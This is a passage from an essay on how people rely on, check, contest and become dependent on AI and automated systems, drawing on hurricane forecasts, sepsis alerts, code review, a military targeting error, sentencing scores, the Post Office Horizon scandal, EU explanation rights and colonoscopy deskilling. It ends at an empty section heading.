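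The model's advantage is also limited to predicting storms' paths. On strength, it only matched the official forecasts, and a blend of models that corrects for their known biases did better. The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was promising on paths in 2025, but Lowry writes that its strength forecasts were worse than a simple forecast from historical averages. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that storms can strengthen within hours, global weather records are too coarse to capture this well, and there are few direct measurements over the open ocean.

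A forecaster who trusted the European model to predict storms' strength because it predicted their paths well would have badly underestimated dangerous storms. Forecasters know about this weakness because they score path and strength predictions separately for every storm. The developers have since added a correction, which cut the errors by a factor of three when they tried it on the 2025 storms.

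The specialist on duty is best placed to catch a bad forecast. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, the hurricane center's Dan Brown points out that the specialist uses live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, while an algorithm doesn't. The specialist can also compare several models and revise the forecast every six hours. Within five days, everyone can see where the storm went. One good forecast could be luck, so Wallace Hogsett, the center's science officer, looks at the whole season, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025).

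### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals had much more trouble noticing the errors of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold the model to hospitals across the United States. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the patient who developed it 63 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and guessing at random would give 50 percent.

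Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. At the alert level the researchers studied, the model raised an alert in 181 stays, but only 22 of those involved sepsis. The other 159 were false alarms, and the model missed the remaining 44 sepsis cases.

A doctor notices false alerts because she examines the patient and finds no sepsis. She is much less likely to notice missed cases, because when a patient has sepsis and there was no alert, she treats the patient and has no particular reason to think about the model. Sánchez similarly says of this case that staff can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use didn't reveal how poorly the model was doing across all patients.

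The hospitals' records contained both the scores and the eventual diagnoses, so an analyst could have compared them for a few thousand past patients before anyone saw an alert. Many hospitals instead relied on figures from the seller, which had the conflict of interest that Goldman warned about with drug trials.

In 2022, Epic released an overhauled version of its sepsis model and, according to the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This should help with differences between hospitals, but *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found a different problem with the original model. Its scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis were about as accurate as chance. The patient records it used include the tests and drugs that doctors order, so a high score could largely reflect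 the doctors' own suspicions and not give them an independent second opinion.

The 2021 figures describe the old version, so a hospital shouldn't use them to judge the new one. It should test the new version on its own patients and leave out any score produced after a doctor had spotted the problem.

### Code that nobody reads

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company met the goal in ten months, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

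Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. People approved about half of all changes without writing anything, both before and after.

The total number of changes also grew, with 3,100 by April 2026 for every 1,000 in early 2025. On that scale, the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from about 110 to about 990. The number that people commented on rose from about 390 to about 650, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before but still falling behind.

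He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But someone has to notice a fault before they undo it, so the share of undone changes could also have stayed the same if the code was worse and fewer people were looking. The researchers warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

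The same trend appears elsewhere, though less sharply. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and 89 percent said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. They may not check every comment, or look for problems the AI reviewer didn't mention.

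A reviewer who knows the program has a good chance of catching an error before it does harm. She can read the change, run it and take as long as she needs, at least if she isn't judged on her number of pull requests. Some errors show up without a reviewer, since a program that crashes usually does so soon, but others, such as a security hole, can stay hidden until an attacker finds them. Developers can often undo a bad change within minutes of learning about it, which is a great advantage over medicine, though they can't undo a leak of customers' records.

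### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a US Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility and that the Pentagon had not released its findings as of November 26.

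The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help plan the attack. Maven combines more than 150 data sources and uses AI to help commanders choose and manage targets. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Most of what the public knows about Maven's role in the strike comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They said the military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it had once been part of. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst reportedly noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

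The officials also said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that some personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing indicates its software failed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports the same findings and denial.

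Palantir and the officials could both be right. If the military expected the software to check the age of the data, and the company considered this the military's job, nobody was checking it. Faults in Forster's Machine likewise fell between two people's jobs. According to one person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was possible, though not that Palantir had promised one.

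On the reported facts, an analyst could have caught the error without understanding a neural network. A recent image would have shown a playground, and there had been years to look. The Pentagon had specialists who assessed the risk to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by about 90 percent, and the officials said none of them reviewed this site. They might have missed the mistake too. Still, a person who has only minutes, and believes the software has already checked, is much less likely to look for a newer image.

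Learning from such errors is also slow. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the US was responsible, yet the findings were still secret nine months later. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, but there is no public count of how many were mistakes, so outsiders can't tell whether Maven makes such errors more or less common.

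### What went with good reliance

The table compares who could have caught an error in each use, and how.

| | Hurricane path | Sepsis alert | Code change | Strike target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could catch an error | Forecaster on duty | Doctor or nurse | Reviewer | Intelligence analyst |
| Information needed | Satellite and aircraft data, other models | An examination and tests | The code, and what it should do | A recent image of the site |
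| Time to act | Days, with an update every six hours | Hours | As long as the review lasts | Reportedly minutes for much of the planning |
| When the system's overall error rate becomes known | During the season | When a hospital compares scores with diagnoses | Partly within days, partly after months or years | Only if the military investigates and counts |
| Can people undo the harm? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | No |

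Hurricane forecasters don't understand DeepMind's model any better than doctors understood Epic's. But they knew how much to rely on it because they had scored every forecast, separately for path and strength, so nobody had to trust Google's own account of the results. They also have fresh information of their own and enough time to use it.

Quick feedback helps, but someone still has to collect it. Sepsis becomes apparent within days, about as quickly as a hurricane's path, yet hospitals used the sepsis model for years without knowing how often it failed. In the MASAI trial, missed cancers took much longer to appear, but the researchers had planned from the start to count them.

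Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. Hurricane forecasting differs from military targeting in nearly every way. Forecasters have scored their work for decades, while militaries face targets that hide and may try to hit 1,000 of them in a day. The cases also became known for different reasons, Minab because so many children died there and DeepMind's model because it did well.

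Comparisons within one field are more informative because fewer other things differ. The European weather model was good at predicting storms' paths but terrible at predicting their strength, even though the same forecasters used it for both. This is strong evidence for scoring each task separately. Breast screening and sepsis alerts were both used in hospitals, but they differ in so many other ways that the contrast between them is only suggestive.

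A single case can still refute a general rule. The hurricane forecasts show that people can rely on a model successfully without understanding it. The Minab case shows that a target can pass through several stages of review without anyone checking the fact that matters. To find out how much independent scoring helps, researchers could study hospitals that are about to install the same prediction model. They could send a randomly chosen half a monthly count of the model's misses and false alarms, then compare patient outcomes between the two groups.

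## Is an accurate decision justified to a person who cannot be told why?

Suppose the hospital has tested its readmission system thoroughly, and the ward doctor has good reason to believe its warning about the man with pneumonia. He still wants to go home and asks her why he shouldn't. If she can tell him only that the system is usually right, she has explained why she believes the warning, but he may feel that she still owes him a reason about his own case.

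### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma, who defended reliance on opaque medical systems, accepted that a doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis without being justified in the treatment she then chooses. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) call this the gap between epistemic and normative justification, and argue that the two are hard to separate in medicine. A system that diagnoses illness relies on some standard of a healthy body. One that recommends chemotherapy may assume that patients will put up with a lot of pain to live a little longer. If neither doctor nor patient can find out what the system assumed, the patient can't object that he would weigh things differently. Véliz and colleagues think this can undermine his informed consent.

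A hospital could avoid some of this by having the system predict survival and side effects separately, and leaving the patient to weigh them.

The man with pneumonia is also free to leave. The doctor can tell him how often the system is right, that she has examined him twice and found nothing, and that nobody knows what prompted the warning. He can then decide, and a good track record may be reason enough for him, as it was for her. A defendant can't turn down a prison sentence, and a loan applicant can't overrule the bank's refusal. People who impose a decision on someone owe that person more than people who offer advice do.

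### The argument from contestability

People who use an AI to make a decision about someone may owe her, among other things, contestability, which is the ability to challenge the grounds of the decision. She can't show that the grounds are mistaken in her case if she doesn't know what they are, and the system's average accuracy doesn't help her do so.

Suppose a bank's system refuses 1,000 loan applicants, and 950 of them would have failed to repay. One of the other 50 is a woman whose file contains the debts of someone with the same name. She could prove this in five minutes with her passport, but the bank hasn't told her that debts were the problem. It can tell her that 95 percent of its refusals are correct, but that figure is the same for every refused applicant and doesn't explain why she was refused.

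Véliz and colleagues give an example in which the data are accurate but out of date. A system learns that people in one postcode, near a toxic factory, tend to have severe cancers, so it is right to rate their cancers as severe when a scan is unclear. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The system may then overestimate the severity of their cancers, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. Véliz and colleagues use the case to show that a reliable system can become unreliable, but it also shows why it is useful to know the grounds for a decision. A patient who learned that her postcode had raised her severity rating could point out that the factory had closed, even if she understood nothing else about the system.

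Appeals don't always make decisions more accurate, though. If 30 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants succeed on appeal, the bank's mistakes fall from 50 to 20. But if its reviewers also approve 40 of the 950 who won't repay, the total rises to 60. Anyone who valued appeals only for their accuracy would then have to abolish them. But appeals also make people with power answer to those they use it on, which may be worth some extra mistakes, especially when the mistakes aren't equally bad. Criminal courts already accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison.

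### Are judges any easier to question?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, support some right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to holding machines to a standard that no person meets. Nobody asks a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling. Hunches and prejudices influence judges without their knowledge. A judge may settle on an outcome first and then look for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

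Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people should expect a machine to explain a decision roughly as an official would, by giving the main factors and how much each one counted. Another option is to tell the person what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night.

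Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard in some cases. One of their examples is Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle of the plane, and the flight-control software pushed the nose down. If we explained this the way we explain each other's actions, we would say the software "believed" the plane was pointing too high. That doesn't reveal that the design relied too heavily on one sensor. Engineers can also inspect and change software much more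 easily than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold software to a higher standard. This is a good argument for giving crash investigators access to the design, but a weaker one for giving it to each person affected, who may be content that a competent investigator has read it.

They also argue that some networks' decisions have no ordinary reasons behind them. A network that recognises dogs may rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, so any translation of it into plain English might be unfaithful. This is a difficulty for Zerilli and colleagues' proposal, but it is more serious for networks that process pixels than for those that process credit files, where each input is something like an income or an address.

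Hill accepts in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people are opaque, but thinks their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so they go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems vary far more and change quickly, so they could discriminate in ways that are new and harder to detect. Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, since two judges can give very different sentences for the same crime. But courts have had centuries to learn how judges go wrong, and have made rules to prevent it, such as barring judges from hearing a relative's case.

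A judge's reasons differ from a network's score in another way, even if Zerilli and colleagues are right about human psychology. Suppose a judge writes that he refused probation because the defendant had broken its terms twice before. Even if the real cause was the defendant's tattoos, the judge has committed himself to the written reason, and an appeal court can overturn the sentence if the record turns out to be another man's. The written reason can therefore be useful to the defendant even if it isn't what caused the decision. A network's score comes with no such commitment, but a person or an institution can make one by stating the grounds of the decision and agreeing to reverse it if those grounds prove false.

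### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

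Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't assess the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret. He could check the facts in his file, but not how the tool used them. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge didn't know how the tool compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people were from Wisconsin.

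In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), the court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that judges may consider risk scores within certain limits, and that the score had not decided this case because the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel), judges may not use a score to lengthen or shorten a sentence. They must also be warned that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates black offenders as high risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but added that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

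The trial judge said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without the scores. If so, the secrecy did not harm Loomis. But the judge was describing his own decision, and Zerilli and colleagues give reason to doubt such accounts.

The ruling also protects defendants only when the score makes no difference. If a judge leans toward probation but chooses prison after seeing a high score, his independent grounds weren't enough for prison, and the defendant goes there because of something he can't examine. The judge gets warnings to be careful, but no guidance on how much less weight to give the score.

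Loomis's complaint was about secrecy, not complexity, so a court could have remedied it by ordering Northpointe to show its method in confidence to an expert for the defence. The expert could then have found out who was in the comparison group.

### Software that courts presumed to be right

In the British Post Office scandal, people had to dispute a computer's figures without access to the evidence that the figures were wrong. Horizon, which the Post Office began to introduce in 1999, was ordinary accounting software, not AI. It calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less than that, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran it, usually for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. It later emerged that bugs could make the software report shortfalls that didn't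 exist.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Law Commission, which had recommended the repeal, thought that most computer errors were either obvious at once or due to someone entering the wrong data.

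Suppose Horizon showed a £20,000 shortfall at a branch. The prosecution still had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but the court presumed that the figure was right, so the subpostmaster had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to defend the figure. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the software, held the records of known bugs, and the Post Office failed to disclose them properly. A subpostmaster who couldn't point to a bug had to explain where the money had gone, even though there might be no money missing. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 of the convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof.

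A presumption like this can do great harm even if the software is nearly always right. In an invented example, 10,000 branches use a system that gives the correct result for 99 percent of them. Fifty subpostmasters are stealing, and the system detects them all. It also wrongly reports a shortfall at 100 honest branches. Prosecutors see only the 150 branches with reported shortfalls, and two-thirds of those subpostmasters are innocent. A court that presumed the system was right because it is right 99 percent of the time would convict all 150.

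A subpostmaster could hardly have noticed such a pattern alone, and helpline staff told many that nobody else was having problems. In 2019, 555 claimants who had pooled their cases persuaded the High Court that bugs had caused false shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the convictions. So a person may need to know what happened to others in order to contest a decision about herself.

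### What must an explanation contain?

A mobile phone company in Vienna refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the courts call CK. An automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that showed very good credit. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

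The case reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a person subject to a significant and fully automated decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the main purpose of this right is to let her contest the decision. The firm must therefore explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can tell which of her data it used. It must do this even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

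If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the protected information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The court ruled that an Austrian law generally denying access in such cases conflicted with EU law. Under a similar rule, a Wisconsin judge could have examined the method behind Loomis's scores.

The requirement to explain what the firm *actually* applied rules out an explanation that merely sounds right. CK could tell something was wrong because the score she received didn't fit the refusal. If the firm had sent her a false explanation that did fit, she would have had no way to know. The Viennese court's expert wanted the firm to give her its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the surrounding year for comparison. Few people could use all that, but a regulator could,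 so it makes sense to give the person the short explanation and have someone with full access check that it is true.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each one. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. But the ability to reverse an output is of limited use to overseers who can't tell when it is wrong.

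Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects a person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation has to answer, and Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this holds even if a person was involved in the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and policing. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A patient in a European hospital might therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a readmission warning.

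Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't postpone Article 86. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for that article. But the regulation also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

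The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by the new dates only if their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### Can anyone explain a system that nobody can follow?

The European court's remark about different data suggests how a company could explain an opaque system. Suppose a neural network had refused CK. The company could change one item in her file, run the network again and see whether the answer changed. If a different address would have got her the contract, the company could truthfully tell her so, even though nobody can interpret the network's weights. CK could reply that the address is out of date, or that where she lives has little to do with whether she can pay €10 a month.

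Such explanations are easy to abuse because many of them can be true at once. A file with 20 items has 20 items that could be changed alone and 190 pairs that could be changed together. The company could tell CK that a higher income would have helped and leave out the address. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to report every one-item change that reverses the result, or by letting applicants choose which changes to test.

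It is also unclear whether a list of such changes describes the "principles" that a company applied. A neural network may have no principle that anyone can state, except that it learned from the records of earlier customers. The court's remark suggests that judges needn't require one. If judges don't require one, a company can probably give a legally sufficient explanation of an opaque system whose inputs are few and familiar. That will be harder for a system that reads free-form notes, because the change that reverses the result might be deleting one odd phrase.

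Much of what a person needs in order to object doesn't depend on following the network's calculations:

| Her objection | What she needs to know | Can people find it out for an opaque system? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts about me are wrong | The data the system used | Yes |
| That fact shouldn't count against me | Which changes would have altered the result | Often, by running it again |
| The system does badly with people like me | Its error rates for different groups | Yes, if someone has tested those groups |
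| It is predicting the wrong thing | What its developers trained it to predict | Yes |
| The reasoning from the facts to the result is faulty | The steps in between | No |

If a refused customer could raise the first four objections with someone who had the power to reverse the decision, he would be better off than many people whom a human bank clerk turns down. The missing steps matter more in a criminal court. A defendant whom a network rates as likely to reoffend could correct his file and check the error rates. But if his file is accurate and the network usually predicts correctly for people like him, he can dispute only the prediction itself, and nobody in the courtroom can tell him why it should be true of him.

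## How does reliance become hard to reverse?

A hospital that no longer trusts its readmission system can switch it off, and a court can stop using risk scores. This causes little disruption in the first month. After twenty years it may be close to impossible, because people will have reorganised their work and training around the system without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

### Too fast to follow, too tangled to change

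In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that building a machine does not guarantee that people can always step in. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had written them. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its work, when their criticism would be useless.

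In one of Wiener's examples, an owner sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible. The off switch works the whole time, but he learns six months too late that he should have used it, and he goes bankrupt. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he gets no information about where his limbs are. Lem's advisers had the same problem, since they had a brake but didn't know when to use it. The factory owner could at least have counted his bottles, whereas hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model had no such visible warning because nobody was counting the cases it missed.

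Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that Wiener's fear had already come true, and not only because of speed. Teams of programmers built the largest programs over many years, and most of those programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. The people who remained didn't understand the whole program and were afraid that changing anything important would break it for good, so they only added to it. Suppose a hospital's old pharmacy program rounds some doses in an odd way. Nobody knows whether this is a mistake or the billing program depends on it, so nobody changes it. The next year someone writes a third program that depends on the other two.

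Weizenbaum thought people had made computers indispensable by choice. Businesses and governments had managed without computers, then rebuilt their work around them until they could no longer do without them. He wanted to keep computers out of some decisions altogether, partly because nobody could understand large programs. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples.

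Neural networks are in one respect easier to replace than the programs he described, because a vendor can train a new network instead of repairing the old one, without understanding either. What people have lost in the meantime, starting with their own abilities, is much harder to replace.

### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned that an expert operator of an industrial plant may become a novice after a long time watching an automatic controller. An experienced operator can change a setting by hand and bring the output smoothly to the new level, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The operator usually has to take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does.

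Operators don't stay in practice by watching an automatic controller. After about half an hour, people can't pay proper attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too severe for anyone to bring under control.

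Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have. People learn to run a plant by doing the work and seeing the results, and they forget most of what they are taught about it in a classroom. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

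Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She told the story to show how much the operators valued their skill. They were presumably also the best prepared for a breakdown.

### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found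 at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who used AI with doctors who didn't, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, which would happen to some extent if those rates had been high by chance.

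Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the rates in the first and last phases were about the same.

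Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have got out of the habit of searching hard, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced doctors in their study had found no more polyps with AI than without, so perhaps they kept their skill because they had never relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, too few to tell much about them.

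The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. However, the team included developers of the AI system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the colonoscopies without AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with tiny growths. The study matched similar patients but didn't assign them at random, so differences between the patients could also explain the gap in cancer findings.

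This matters for the most common defence of the Polish doctors. In a letter with the same title as the original study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who get reliable help with one part of a task practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. For example, they might take more care to expose the hidden parts of the bowel. This would be a good exchange, but somebody has to check whether doctors are making it.

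In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez calls it a signal from a single study. Both descriptions seem right. Doctors' attention may plausibly lapse while they use AI, but nobody has shown a lasting loss of skill among doctors who learned without it. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to doctors who have AI from their first day, and none of these studies followed such doctors.

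The Polish figures also show how difficult it can become to tell whether adopting a system was a mistake. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies with it and 22.4 percent without it, so a trial at that point would show a higher detection rate with AI. But the same clinics had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they had any AI. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 percent could be due to chance. If it is real, the clinics could correctly conclude from such a trial that they should not switch the AI off immediately, and still be misled about whether introducing it had helped.

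### A small model of skill and delegation

A simple model shows how a series of sensible decisions can lead to this position. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let *s* be doctors' skill, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the share of cases they delegate to a system. In each period, which might be a few months, their skill changes by

*r*(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − λ*ds*

Doctors learn only from the cases they keep, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. They forget faster when they delegate more and have more skill to lose. Skill settles where learning and forgetting are equal, at *r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + λ*d*], where *d* is the share of cases delegated, *r* is the learning rate and λ is the forgetting rate. If *r* is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, skill settles at 0.67 when doctors delegate half of their cases and at 0.18 when they delegate 90%.

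Suppose doctors with no skill are right in about 65 percent of cases, doctors with full skill are right in about 95 percent, and accuracy rises evenly with skill. The system's accuracy stays at about 80 percent.

| Share delegated | Skill settles at | Doctors right on the cases they keep | Total right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 95% | 950 |
| Half | 0.67 | 85% | 825 |
| Nine tenths | 0.18 | 70% | 790 |
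| All | 0 | – | 800 |

The hospital has too few doctors to judge every case, so it delegates half to the system. Then an epidemic forces it to delegate nine tenths for four periods. The doctors' skill falls from 0.67 to 0.49, and they are now right in about 79.6 percent of their cases, slightly less often than the system. When the epidemic ends, a manager compares the two and sees no reason to give the doctors their cases back. The doctors keep getting worse, so each later comparison favors the system more. Eventually the hospital would do better to delegate the last tenth as well. If the epidemic had lasted only three periods, the doctors would still have been right in 80.7 percent of their cases, and the manager would have given their cases back.

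She never misread the figures, yet the hospital ends up with 790 cases right instead of 825. It can still go back, but its results would get worse first. If it returned half of the cases to the doctors, it would make about 97 extra mistakes over the first five periods of 1,000 cases each, and it wouldn't make up for them until the thirteenth period. A manager who had to show results within a year or two would probably give up.

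The trap depends on the system being less accurate than a fully skilled doctor and on skill coming back slowly. If the system were right 95 percent of the time, the hospital could delegate everything and lose no accuracy. If doctors recovered their skill within weeks, as the Norwegian trial gives some reason to hope, the manager could reverse her decision with little loss. A hospital could test this by having a few doctors work without the system for a while and recording how quickly they improve.

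### When nobody is left to check

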